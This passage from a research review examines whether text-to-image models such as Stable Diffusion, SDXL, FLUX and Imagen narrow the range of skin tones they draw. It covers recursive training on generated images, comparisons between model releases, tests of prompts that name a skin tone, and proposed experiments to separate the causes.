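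When generated faces made up more than 10% of the data, the later faces also became very similar to one another. The distortion spread to unrelated prompts, including one about a dog walker in a field of sunflowers. Bohacek and Farid give no scores by demographic group, so their results don't show whether darker-skinned faces deteriorated sooner. The design was also unlikely to reveal a fall in any group's share, because the data were balanced and the prompts named each group.

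To test recovery, the researchers retrained the model that had learned from 25% generated faces for five more rounds on real photographs. Its FID returned to the original level, but some faces remained distorted. Its average CLIP score for matching the prompt was 27.3, compared with 35.1 for the original model, and its scores varied more from image to image.

### Drift that does not favour the majority

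In *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on its own images for ten rounds, using 1,000 captions from COCO. They then generated 100 images for each of ten occupations. The share of women generally rose, even in occupations where women were already a large majority. If the repeated training had simply favoured the larger group, the share of women would have fallen in male-dominated occupations.

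The cause appeared to be colour saturation, which increased in each round. Hu and colleagues suspected that the model associated saturated colours with women. When they reduced the saturation after every round, the gender balance in most occupations moved back towards its original level.

The experiment didn't measure skin tone, but the same change in colour could distort the results of a study that did. For skin with an L* of 60, raising b*, the yellow component, from 15 to 20 lowers the typology angle from 34° to 27°. That crosses the 28° border between the classes usually called intermediate and tan, although the skin is no darker. A loop that only made the pictures more colourful could therefore seem to increase the share of darker skin.

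Passing images and descriptions back and forth between models can also change who appears, without any retraining. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), one model generated an image of a person, another described it, and the description became the next prompt. In trials that began with text, most of the people shown were young, female and light-skinned. The trials had only five steps for each emotion, so they can't support a statistical conclusion. They do raise the possibility that automatic captions that omit skin tone add to the loss of minority skin tones when models are trained repeatedly on generated images.

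A class's share of the output can stay stable while the images in it change. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) studied small pictures of clothing, with bags as the rare class. Each round of training mixed real pictures with generated ones, some of them altered with random noise. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Other images had changed enough to be labelled as bags, while typical bags had become less typical. Similarly, a count of faces by race could stay constant while the people in a group came to look different.

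### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in what they trained and in how much real data they kept.

| Study | Model trained in each round | Rounds | Generated share of the data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues, faces | New autoencoder | Several | Grows as images accumulate | Gender variety survives; glasses seem to vanish |
| Wyllie and colleagues, faces | Generator | 5 to 10 | 100% | One gender vanishes in CelebA; shares hold in FairFace |
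| Chen and colleagues | OpenCLIP or captioner | 1 | 0 to 100% | No consistent change in bias |
| Bohacek and Farid | Stable Diffusion 2.1, retrained | 5 | 0 to 100% | Distortion at every dose above zero |
| Hu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned | 10 | 100% | Share of women rises |

The hardest results to reconcile are the collapse that Bohacek and Farid found at 3.3% and the stability that Gerstgrasser and colleagues found under accumulation. One likely reason for the difference is that Bohacek and Farid kept retraining the same network, so damage could persist in its weights as well as in its data, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained each language model from scratch. Bohacek and Farid also used only 900 images and passed through them 50 times in each round, so the flaws in a few generated faces had many chances to influence the model. A developer who trains a new model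 on billions of images is closer to the accumulation experiments, while a hobbyist who repeatedly fine-tunes a public model is closer to Bohacek and Farid's.

These experiments make it plausible that recursive training can remove a group, but they don't establish that it removes dark-skinned people. None of the retraining experiments measured the skin colour of the people in the generated images. Where group shares changed, the direction seems to have depended on the model's particular errors as well as on which group was smaller.

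### An experiment that could decide the matter

A direct test would be to train the same text-to-image model from scratch in several parallel loops. Every loop would start from the same photographs of people whose skin tones are known, for example with 10% having dark skin.

| Loop | Training data after the first round | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | The original photographs again | Shows losses that need no generated images |
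| Replacement | Only the latest model's images | Shows the effect in the most severe case |
| Accumulation | A random sample of all real and generated images so far | Imitates data collection from the web |
| Accumulation with selection | The same, but with high guidance and a reward model choosing the generated images | Adds the pressures of ordinary use |

The first three loops would use a guidance scale of 1 and no selection. Each would need several independent runs, because a group's share can rise or fall by chance in any one run. The captions should sometimes leave out skin tone, so that they don't keep the group's share fixed.

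After every round, the researchers would generate images of people from prompts that specify the lighting but not the skin tone. For each prompt, they would record the share of images showing people with dark skin and the full spread of skin lightness (L*), and human reviewers would check a sample of the measurements. Detecting a fall in the share with dark skin from 10% to 8% would take about 3,200 images per model, before allowing for differences between runs.

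Repeated training takes a lot of computation, but Zhang and colleagues offer a possible shortcut. They trained many models for a single round and used the results to forecast the risk that a rare group would lose more than half of its typical members after six rounds. For nine of ten simple models, the average forecast error was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points. The method could help researchers choose which conditions to test with a full set of runs.

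If dark skin became rarer in the plain accumulation loop but not in the loop with real images only, training on generated images would itself be causing the loss under fairly realistic conditions. If dark skin became rarer only after the researchers added selection, training on generated images would be carrying forward a loss that began with guidance or the reward model.

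## Do newer releases draw a narrower range of skin tones?

The experiments on recursive training used models that researchers built or retrained themselves, but most people use published releases. Researchers can compare these by giving an old release and a new one the same prompts and measuring the skin in the pictures. In the most direct comparison of this kind, SDXL drew a much narrower range of skin tones than Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. Audits of later models don't show that the narrowing continued, but none of them also measured skin colour in an older release.

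### Skin tones in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and SDXL

Wilson and colleagues built their prompts from a published list of 93 stigmatised identities, which includes diseases, disabilities, religions, jobs and ethnic groups. Each prompt asked for a front-facing colour photo of a person with that identity, against a neutral background in daylight. A neutral prompt left out the identity. They generated 50 images per prompt with each release, about 14,000 in all. For each image they measured lightness (L*) and the colour difference (ΔE) from the average colour for its prompt.

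| | 1.5 | 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average L*, stigmatised identities | 66.5 | 59.6 | 57.5 |
| Standard deviation of L* | 10.94 | 11.09 | 8.16 |
| Average ΔE, stigmatised identities | 8.17 | 8.37 | 4.56 |
| Average L*, neutral prompt | 66.84 | 58.13 | 58.29 |
| Average ΔE, neutral prompt | 7.98 | 8.39 | 4.79 |
| Average L*, ethnic groups | 62.23 | 54.76 | 48.94 |
| Average ΔE, ethnic groups | 7.18 | 7.92 | 5.04 |

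Skin tones became darker on average and their range narrowed, but these changes mostly happened at different times. Between 1.5 and 2.1, average lightness fell by about 7 points while the range hardly changed. Between 2.1 and SDXL, average lightness fell by only 2 points, but ΔE fell by 46% and the standard deviation of L* by 26%. The difference is clearest for the neutral prompt, where average lightness was almost the same in 2.1 and SDXL but ΔE fell from 8.39 to 4.79, although this comparison uses only 50 images per release. The darkening and the narrowing therefore probably have different causes.

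The narrowing was also widespread, with ΔE falling significantly between 2.1 and SDXL in 11 of the 12 groups of identities that Wilson and colleagues adopted from an earlier study. The exception was a group with a single prompt, about people who are working class or poor.

The table estimates how these changes affect the share of dark skin, assuming that lightness in each release follows a bell curve with the published mean and standard deviation.

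| Lightness | 1.5 | 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| L* below 60 (the usual cut-off for dark skin) | 28% | 52% | 62% |
| L* below 41 | 1.0% | 4.7% | 2.2% |
| L* above 75 | 22% | 8% | 1.6% |

On these assumptions, a count of dark-skinned people would rise with every release, even though the darkest skin becomes about half as common between 2.1 and SDXL and the lightest nearly disappears. Most of the people SDXL draws have medium skin that is just dark enough to count as dark.

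### Larger differences between prompts

Average skin tone differed more between prompts in newer releases, even as the people drawn for any one prompt became more alike. The gap between the highest and lowest average L* values among the 12 identity groups was 9 points in 1.5, 12 in 2.1 and 25 in SDXL. Much of the last increase comes from the prompt about people who are working class or poor. That prompt mentions no race, but its average fell from 52.93 to 38.06. Without that prompt, the gap still grew from 8 points in 1.5 to 14 in SDXL.

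The average L* for the prompt for Black or African American people changed almost as much, falling from 45.88 in 2.1 to 32.68 in SDXL. That is more than six times the fall for stigmatised identities as a whole. African skin averaged 39.6 in the instrument readings that Lu, Xiao and colleagues analysed. SDXL may therefore draw Black people with darker skin than is typical, although measurements from pictures and instruments aren't strictly comparable.

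These two prompts produced about 2% of SDXL's images, close to the share that falls below an L* of 41 on the bell curve. Much of the very dark skin SDXL draws may therefore come from only a few prompts. If so, users who never mention race or poverty would seldom see it.

Wilson and colleagues also report that 2.1 and SDXL gave multiracial people dark skin, with an average L* of 60 or less. They interpret this as hypodescent, the practice of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the more stigmatised group. The evidence for that is weak, because images from the neutral prompt averaged about 58 in both releases, which is also under 60.

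### Could lighting explain the narrowing?

If SDXL follows instructions more reliably than older releases, it may also produce the requested daylight and neutral background more often. Lighting would then vary less between pictures, and measured skin tones would become more uniform even if the people depicted were just as varied.

Variation in lighting could explain the whole fall in the spread of L* only if it contributed a standard deviation of √(11.09² − 8.16²) = 7.5 points in 2.1 and none in SDXL. A contribution that large would be surprising, because L* changed by at most 6 points in Thong and colleagues' relighting test. The hue angle stayed stable in that test, yet its spread was up to 46% smaller in SDXL's images than in those from the older releases.

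Lighting may explain part of the narrowing, but probably not all of it. SDXL may also give most portraits similar colour grading, which could reduce the spread of both lightness and hue.

### Race and gender in four releases

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compared the same three releases and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They used 20 occupations, with five wordings for each and 20 images per wording, or 2,000 images per release. DeepFace, a face-analysis program, labelled the race and gender of each person. The table's row for all other groups is calculated from the two rows above it.

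| Share of images | 1.5 | 2.1 | SDXL | 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 56.7% | 57.1% | 60.7% | 62.0% |
| Asian | 18.0% | 16.1% | 13.3% | 15.2% |
| All other groups | 25.3% | 26.8% | 26.0% | 22.8% |
| Men | 77.0% | 77.3% | 81.0% | 70.1% |

The White share of images rose with each release, but up to SDXL the rise was mainly matched by a fall in the Asian share. Black, Middle Eastern, Latino and Indian people together made up about a quarter of the images until Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, when their share fell by about 3 percentage points. The pattern up to SDXL fits the finding that dark skin did not become rarer overall between 1.5 and SDXL, although race is only a rough guide to skin tone.

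Gupta and Brown did not test the racial differences statistically. A simple test on their percentages gives a p-value of about 0.0006 for the rise from 56.7% to 62.0%, and about 0.02 for the change from 2.1 to SDXL. The overall rise is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in generating the images. But the test doesn't account for DeepFace's errors or show that other occupations would give the same result.

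The gender imbalance was greatest in SDXL and eased in later releases, while the White share kept rising.

Image size may have affected the results for SDXL. Gupta and Brown ran every release at 512 by 512 pixels, but Podell, English and colleagues (2023) report in *SDXL* that they finished training that model on images of about 1024 by 1024 pixels. At half that width, SDXL may produce different or poorer pictures, which DeepFace may also label less accurately. The study used a guidance scale of 7.5 for all four releases, so a difference in that setting can't explain the changes.

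### Variety in whole images

Astolfi and colleagues found in 2024 that newer releases of Stable Diffusion produced less varied images. They generated images from captions of everyday photographs with versions 1.5 and 2.1, SDXL and SDXL Turbo, and scored them for variety, realism and how well they matched the prompt. Except with SDXL Turbo, they also varied the guidance scale, starting from almost no guidance.

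They then plotted the Pareto front for each pair of goals, which consists of the settings that no other setting beats on both. On these fronts, versions 1.5 and 2.1 produced the most varied images. SDXL matched prompts best, and Turbo did well on realism but lost a lot of variety. The older releases could produce more variety than SDXL did at any guidance scale tested, so SDXL's default guidance scale is unlikely to be the only reason for its lower variety.

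Some of the variety in the older releases may come from mistakes in following prompts. For example, pictures of "a dog holding a frisbee" vary more if the model sometimes leaves out the frisbee. A release that follows prompts better would remove this variety without losing anything the user wanted. A narrower range of skin tones for "a person" is different, because the prompt gives no reason to prefer one tone.

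Astolfi and colleagues also generated images of 27 everyday objects in each of six world regions, with prompts such as "a car in Africa". The newer releases again produced less varied images in every region. However, SDXL narrowed Africa's gap with Europe and with the Americas, both in variety and in how well the images matched the prompt. SDXL Turbo, the distilled version, lost much of this gain on one set of measures and all of it on another. Because these images were of objects, they don't show whether SDXL drew African people with more or less variety.

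### Models from 2024 to 2026

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) adapts Wilson and colleagues' method to three newer models: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, Google's Imagen 4 Fast and Black Forest Labs' FLUX Schnell. The team used each model to generate 100 ID-style portraits for each of 150 prompts, which named an occupation, a place or a surname.

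Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo drew the darkest skin on average and the widest range of tones. Imagen 4 Fast drew the lightest and most uniform skin. An AI classifier labelled 172 of the 15,000 people Imagen drew as Black, about 1%. Among people labelled Black, average skin lightness (L*) was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion, 48.0 for FLUX and 50.1 for Imagen.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo had the widest range of the three models, even though it is distilled and newer than SDXL. This counts against the idea that every new release has a narrower range than the last, but it doesn't show that the range recovered after SDXL. Surnames and places may produce a wider mix of people than diseases and disabilities do, and Mucher and colleagues averaged the colour of all skin pixels instead of selecting the main clusters.

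A wide range of skin tones also doesn't guarantee varied faces. Stable Diffusion's faces had the highest average similarity of the three models, as measured by a face-recognition network. In all three models, darker-skinned faces resembled one another more than lighter-skinned ones did. For Imagen, the average similarity was 0.405 among faces with an L* below 40 and 0.183 among those between 40 and 55, but the darker group had only 40 faces.

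Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, examined two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. He generated 1,600 images with each, using four neutral prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". DeepFace labelled 96.4% of the people White. The table shows skin tone for the prompt "a person".

| | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
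| Average on the Monk scale (1 is lightest, 10 darkest) | 3.52 | 5.14 |
| Standard deviation on the Monk scale | 1.48 | 0.61 |
| Fitzpatrick types I and II | 94.3% | 28.4% |
| Fitzpatrick type III | 5.5% | 53.5% |
| Fitzpatrick types IV to VI | 0.2% | 17.9% |

Google's model appears to draw a narrower range for this prompt on the Monk scale but a wider one by Fitzpatrick type. This is probably because the lightest steps of the Monk scale are close in colour, so a model's output can spread over several of them while the skin looks much the same. A spread in scale steps is therefore less informative than a difference in colour.

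The labels and the colour measurements are also inconsistent for dark skin. DeepFace labelled 38 of the people from GPT Image as Black, but the colour measurement placed only about four people in type IV or darker. Either many of the labels were wrong or Balestri's correction for lighting made some dark skin too light. Either way, the study is better evidence that both models mostly draw White people than that they almost never draw dark skin.

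Other audits cover more models but say less about skin tone.

- Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, tested several releases from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 3.5 along with FLUX, Imagen 3, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly. All of them except Firefly drew much less variety in gender and race than the prompts allowed. Firefly did better, but it also changed people's gender or race where the prompt had settled it. The scores combine gender and race, so they can't show a trend in either.
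- Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, conclude that general-purpose models have become less biased over time. Their prompts asked for random objects, and their measures of bias included objects that nobody had requested. The conclusion is compatible with a narrower range of skin tones.
- *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025) reports people of colour, not counting Asian people, in 21 of 1,612 DALL-E depictions and 35 of 819 FLUX images of people in technical and scientific jobs. Of FLUX's 35, 33 came from English prompts and only two from German ones, so the language of the prompt may affect such comparisons.

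### What changed between the releases

The best evidence for a narrower range is for the change from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to SDXL, so the causes must be among the differences between those two releases. The table compares how the three releases in Wilson and colleagues' skin tone measurements were built.

| | 1.5 | 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | LAION-5B | LAION-5B | Undisclosed internal dataset |
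| Known filtering | Images under 512 pixels removed; score for attractiveness | Adult content removed, strictly at first and then less so | Small images kept |
| Text encoder | CLIP | OpenCLIP | CLIP and a larger OpenCLIP |
| Denoising network | 860 million parameters | 865 million | 2.6 billion |
| Usual guidance scale | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Distilled | No | No | No |
| Tuning with a reward model | None described | None described | None described, but users voted on test images |

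Wilson and colleagues used the Diffusers software library with its default settings but didn't state the values. The guidance scales are the library's usual defaults.

SDXL also handles image size differently from older releases, whose developers either discarded training images below a minimum size or enlarged them. Podell and colleagues instead gave the network each image's original height and width, along with the position of any crop. Without this method, they would have had to discard 39% of their first training set for being under 256 pixels on one side. SDXL's normal settings for generating an image specify the look of a large, uncropped photograph.

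Stable Diffusion 3 changed even more at once. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) describes a new network design, with separate weights for text and images, and a new way of mixing images with noise during training. The rise in the White share from SDXL to Stable Diffusion 3 Medium could come from either of these changes, from the data or from something else.

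### Could generated images have caused the narrowing?

Wilson and colleagues suggest that SDXL's narrower range may be an instance of model collapse and recommend limiting the use of synthetic or augmented training data. They also point to the augmentation strategies that SDXL introduced. But the strategies Podell and colleagues describe give the network information about the size and cropping of its training images, and don't involve training on the output of earlier models.

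Model collapse is unlikely to explain the range of skin tones in the older releases, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. Both were trained on images from LAION-5B, which appeared in March 2022, five months before the first public release of Stable Diffusion. LAION-5B does contain some images from earlier generators, as Alemohammad and colleagues showed. The two releases' output also varied in lightness about as much as real photographs. The standard deviation of lightness (L*) was 10.94 for 1.5 and 11.09 for 2.1, compared with 10.06 to 12.00 in three collections of real faces.

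SDXL came out in July 2023, and Stability AI hasn't said when it collected the training images. They could include pictures that people made with Stable Diffusion in the preceding year. A rough calculation shows how many would be needed. Suppose that SDXL copies the spread of L* in its data, that real people in the data have a standard deviation of 11.09, and that generated people have the same average lightness but a smaller standard deviation, s. If generated images make up a fraction g of the people, then

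8.16² = (1 − g) · 11.09² + g · s².

If all the generated people had the same lightness (s = 0), g would have to be 46%. With a more realistic but still very narrow spread of 5 points, g would have to be 58%. Typical output from 1.5 or 2.1, with a spread of about 11 points, would barely narrow the range at any proportion.

It is hard to believe that around half of the people in SDXL's dataset were generated and so uniform. Recursive training can do more damage than this mixing formula implies, since Bohacek and Farid found severe distortion with only 3.3% generated faces. But their model produced visibly broken faces, whereas participants in Podell and colleagues' user study chose the basic version of SDXL 37% of the time and Stable Diffusion 2.1 only 7%, with most of the remaining choices going to a refined version of SDXL. Training on generated images is therefore the least likely of the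 four explanations for the change from 2.1 to SDXL. It is more plausible for releases from 2024 onwards, but no study has shown a continued loss of range in those releases.

### Data, sampling or preference?

Scarce data could explain the narrowing if SDXL's dataset contained less varied people than LAION-5B, which can't be ruled out because the dataset is undisclosed. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the model may rely too heavily on a few training examples of stigmatised identities. However, ΔE fell by 43% for the neutral prompt, almost as much as for the stigmatised identities, and pictures of people in general are not scarce.

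The known data filters also don't explain the changes in skin-tone range well. Version 2.1 had as wide a range as 1.5, despite the strict filter used for 2.0. SDXL's training then kept small images that older methods would have discarded. The 2.0 filter may have contributed to the darkening between 1.5 and 2.1, but the text encoder changed at the same step, and the evidence doesn't separate their effects.

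Stronger influence of the prompt fits the pattern better. Guidance exaggerates whatever the prompt makes more likely, so it can make images from different prompts differ more while making the people within each prompt more alike. SDXL shows both effects. Its usual guidance scale is lower than that of the older releases, but this doesn't rule out a stronger influence, because the same scale can have different effects in different networks. A scale of 5 in SDXL could have a stronger effect than 7.5 did in 2.1 if SDXL's two text encoders and larger network widen the gap between its predictions with and without a prompt.

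Guidance probably isn't the whole cause, since SDXL's images were less varied than those of the older releases in Astolfi and colleagues' tests even with guidance turned down. The size setting could also contribute. Large photographs on the web may more often be professional portraits with even lighting and make-up. The default settings steer SDXL towards the look of a large photograph, so they could shift its output towards such portraits, even though the training data included smaller and more varied pictures. Nobody appears to have tested this for skin tone.

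Selecting for human preference could also narrow the range without making skin lighter overall. If people tend to choose the most typical picture for each prompt, developers who follow their votes may end up with a model that draws typical people. A general preference for lighter skin fits the data less well, because average skin lightness stayed the same in images from the neutral prompt, and skin became much darker in images from the prompt for Black people. Stability AI collected votes while developing SDXL but hasn't explained how it used them.

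The later models provide weak evidence that preference tuning may narrow the range of skin tones. According to the documentation that Mannering and colleagues checked, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large was not preference-tuned, and its distilled version had the widest range of skin tones in Mucher and colleagues' audit. One model can't establish the cause, especially since the three models in the audit came from different companies and differ in almost every other respect.

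The most plausible explanation for SDXL's narrower range is therefore that the model stays closer to a typical picture for each prompt. The text encoders, the larger network, the size setting and selection by users could all have contributed, but existing measurements can't show how much each one did.

### Comparisons that would separate the causes

Researchers could test several of these causes by changing one thing at a time and measuring skin tone with the same prompts and software.

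| Comparison | What stays the same | Cause it tests |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL at guidance scales from 1 to 10 | Weights and size setting | Guidance |
| SDXL with the original image size set to 256, 512 and 1024 pixels | Weights and guidance scale | The request for a large photograph |
| SDXL before and after tuning with a reward model | Starting weights and sampling settings | Human preference |
| SDXL's design trained with and without generated images | Design, number of images and sampling settings | Training on generated images |
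| The designs of 2.1 and SDXL, each trained on both LAION-5B and SDXL's dataset | Sampling settings | Data versus design |

The first two comparisons need only the public weights, an ordinary graphics card and, if the effect is large, a small number of images. If lightness follows a bell curve, a study needs about 85 images per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the standard deviation of L* from 11.09 to 8.16, and about 700 to detect a fall of 10%.

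Testing the effect of human preference tuning is also practical, because researchers can tune a finished model without retraining it from scratch. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which small add-ons for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev were trained with a reward for variety across groups. Racial variety increased while image quality stayed about the same. Since the original weights and the sampling method did not change, the tuning must have caused the difference. The experiment measured race, not skin colour, but the same design with an ordinary reward model would show whether preference tuning narrows the range of skin tones.

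FLUX.1-dev would be a poor choice for testing guidance because its developer trained it to imitate the output of a guided model. A user can change its guidance setting but can't recover the unguided model's predictions. SDXL doesn't have this limitation.

The last comparison in the table would be the most informative about the change from 2.1 to SDXL. If both designs drew a narrow range after training on SDXL's dataset and a wide one after training on LAION-5B, the cause would be the data. If SDXL's design drew a narrow range with either dataset, the cause would be the text encoders, the network or the handling of image size. Only Stability AI could run this exact comparison, unless it gave other researchers access to SDXL's training images.

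## Are rare images missing from the model or only rarely drawn?

A model that seldom draws dark-skinned people may never have learned to draw them well, or it may be able to but rarely do it. If a user can get the missing images from the same model by changing the prompt, settings or starting noise, then training did not erase them, and the sampling method and the model's defaults are more likely causes. If only retraining brings the images back, scarce data or training on generated images becomes a more plausible cause.

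Prompting a model for a rare image can't conclusively show whether the image is missing from the model or only rarely drawn. A model may draw a dark-skinned astronaut by combining two things it learned separately, so success doesn't prove that the training data contained such a picture. Failure may come from the text encoder rather than the network that generates the image. Preference tuning can also change what a model draws by default while leaving it able to draw other images on request.

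### When the prompt leaves skin tone open

Lucie Joerg of Albany Medical College and colleagues audited AI-generated pictures of skin disease, where the absence of dark skin has practical consequences. According to Patient Care Online's *AI-Generated Dermatologic Images Show Poor Diagnostic Accuracy, Underrepresent Skin of Color*, they asked four generators in June and July 2024 for photos of people with each of 20 common conditions, producing 4,000 images. Two dermatology residents then judged whether each image in a sample of 200 showed the intended disease, without knowing which generator had made it.

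| Generator | Dark skin | Rated as showing the right disease |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe Firefly | 38.1% | 0.94% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 6.0% | 22% |
| Midjourney | 3.9% | 12.2% |
| Stable Diffusion | 8.7% | 22.5% |

Joerg and colleagues report an overall share of 10.2% for dark skin, but the four generators' rates average 14.2%. These figures agree only if the generators contributed unequal numbers of images. The researchers also report that Firefly's share matched US census data, which implies a baseline near 40%. A national survey placed only 12.6% of Americans in the two darkest Fitzpatrick types, so the baseline probably reflects race or includes medium skin. The shares for ChatGPT-4o, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion are below both the baseline and the survey figure.

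Firefly produced the most varied skin tones but by far the least accurate depictions of disease. With two raters and about 50 images per generator, its 0.94% accuracy amounts to a single favourable rating. A lecturer who chose Firefly for its variety would therefore show students dark skin without the intended disease. The other three generators would mostly supply light skin, usually with the wrong disease. Joerg and colleagues warn that such pictures could reinforce clinicians' biases and make diagnosis less accurate for patients with darker skin. Lu cites research in which physicians already diagnosed these patients less accurately.

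The audit can't show whether the generators were able to draw these diseases on dark skin, because the prompts never specified it. Such images may be missing from the models altogether, since photographs of some diseases on dark skin are so scarce. Repeating the audit with skin tone in the prompts and having dermatologists rate the results would test this.

Changing one word in the prompt can produce darker skin in ordinary portraits. The table shows the share of faces in the darker half of the Monk scale for each generator, from Maurya and colleagues' comparison of high- and low-income portraits.

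| Generator | High income | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5 Image Mini | 2.1% | 40.3% |
| Grok 2 Image | 8.6% | 35.0% |

Google's model drew nobody in the darker half of the Monk scale in about 420 high-income portraits, but about one in six of its low-income portraits showed darker skin. An auditor who used only the high-income prompts might have wrongly concluded that the model could not draw it. Skin tones also varied more in the low-income portraits, with a standard deviation of 1.12, compared with 0.82 in the high-income ones. But the average for low-income portraits was only between 4.4 and 5.1 in all three generators, so most of the darker faces were probably just past the midpoint of the scale. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the models can draw medium-brown skin, but much weaker evidence that they can draw very dark skin.

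Words unrelated to skin or money also affected skin tone. Maurya and colleagues made a second version of each prompt that asked for no makeup, a neutral expression and a plain background. With these instructions, the share of low-income portraits in the darker half fell from 37% to 24%. The gap between income groups seemed to narrow slightly, but the change was within the margin of error for every generator.

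Income may have this effect only when the prompt mentions it. Mucher and colleagues compared the skin tones of people labelled Black in FLUX Schnell's occupation portraits with the median US earnings for each job and found no statistically significant relationship. They looked only within one racial group, so pay and race could still be linked.

Places and surnames also served as indirect cues. Imagen 4 Fast drew a smaller share of Black people than the census share for every prompt where the census share was above 5%, and the gap was largest for places and surnames where the census share exceeded 40%. An indirect cue that works on one model may therefore fail on another, so explicit instructions are the better test.

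### When the prompt names a skin tone

Lu tested prompts that explicitly named a skin tone on SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 Large Turbo and FLUX.1-dev. A language model wrote the prompts, combining one of six tones, from "pale skin" to "dark skin", with varied hairstyles, clothes, lighting and backgrounds. For each tone, each image model drew 100 pictures of women and 100 of men. Human annotators then judged the skin tone, trying to allow for the lighting.

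| Model | Correct tone out of six | Typical error in steps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 61.1% | 0.78 | Draws dark skin as brown, and light skin too dark |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Large Turbo | 57.5% | 1.00 | Confuses the middle tones |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56.1% | 1.06 | Misses the lighter tones |

The typical error is the square root of the published mean squared error. All three models did better than guessing, which would be right about 17% of the time, so they had learned a good deal about what the words mean.

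SDXL's result is the most informative, because SDXL drew a much narrower range than its predecessors when the prompt left skin tone open, yet followed instructions about tone better than the two newer models did. Most of the range missing from its default pictures is therefore still available on request, which fits the view that SDXL stays close to a typical picture for each prompt. The darkest tone may be a partial exception, although SDXL can produce very dark pixels, since it gave Black people an average lightness (L*) of about 33 in Wilson and colleagues' measurements. Lu's annotators may have set a stricter standard, or the varied scenes in the prompts may have shifted the skin towards brown.

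FLUX's success at drawing pale skin depended heavily on the rest of the prompt. The model drew it correctly in 49 of 200 pictures. It succeeded in 33 of the 40 whose prompts mentioned things like snow or night, but in only 16 of the other 160 (10%). It also tended to give people with braids darker skin, even when the prompt said "pale". Lu attributes both patterns to associations in the training data.

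Lu concludes that prompts alone can't remove these biases. A prompt can recover pale skin, for example by adding snow, but only by changing the picture. FLUX can draw each part of a pale woman with braids on a sunny pier, but it tends not to combine them. The tail of the distribution consists largely of such combinations, so a model that can draw every skin tone can still fail on many rare images.

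Lu fine-tuned SDXL by training a small add-on on the *TrueSkin* dataset, and accuracy rose from 61.1% to 64.8%, a gain of 44 pictures in 1,200. Chance could explain the gain, since a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.06. The dataset is better evidence of what models can draw. Of its 1,701 pictures of dark skin, 1,563 came from FLUX.1-dev, and annotators had agreed on the tone in each. FLUX can evidently produce many pictures of dark skin when someone asks for them and discards the failures.

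In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) tested how much requests for particular groups can change the mix of people in generated images. Their program replaces a prompt such as "a doctor" with several versions that specify a race, ethnicity or skin tone, and divides the images among them to match a target the user chooses. If the user wants a realistic target, a language model looks up population statistics. If it finds none, the program aims for equal numbers of all six Fitzpatrick skin types.

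One study used Realistic Vision 5.1, a photorealistic variant of Stable Diffusion, to generate images of people in 30 occupations. Fewer than 2% of the people in high-status jobs had dark skin (type V or VI), compared with over 48% in low-status jobs. The model could therefore draw dark skin but rarely did so for high-status jobs. When a program divided the images equally among groups, the share for high-status jobs rose to 30%.

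To compare models, they sorted the faces into light, medium and dark and computed

error = Σ (pᵢ − 1/3)²,

where pᵢ is the share of each band. The error is 0 for equal shares and 0.67 if every face falls in one band.

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Prompts divided among groups |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision 5.1 | 0.129 | 0.030 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0.147 | 0.013 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
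| DALL-E 2 | 0.029 | 0.007 |

SDXL Turbo had the largest error at first and one of the smallest afterwards. It is a distilled model, so distillation had not removed its ability to draw the three bands. However, the bands are wide, and the error measures only each band's share, not the range of tones within it.

Adding a word for skin tone doesn't always produce balance. Nizam and Davis ran three earlier correction methods on Realistic Vision, and two of them made the mix of skin tones less even than no correction did. One of these, EntiGen, adds fixed phrases to the prompt, and it gave dark skin to 77 to 93% of people, depending on the status of the job. Nizam and Davis suggest that the model responds strongly to descriptions of dark skin and hardly at all to descriptions of light skin because captions often mention the first but seldom the second, though they did not test this against the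 training captions. If they are right, the shortage of dark skin in pictures of doctors is partly due to what the model draws by default, since a short phrase can more than reverse it.

### Samplers that look for rare images

Researchers can also look for rare images without describing them. Um and colleagues developed one such method, minority guidance, from their argument about the denoiser's bias. It has four steps.

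1. It computes each training image's minority score, the measure of how unusual an image is.
2. It sorts the images into levels, from the most common to the rarest.
3. It trains a classifier to recognise the level of a noisy image.
4. During generation, it uses the classifier to push each denoising step towards a chosen level l:

new direction = usual direction + w · ∇ log P(l | x_t).

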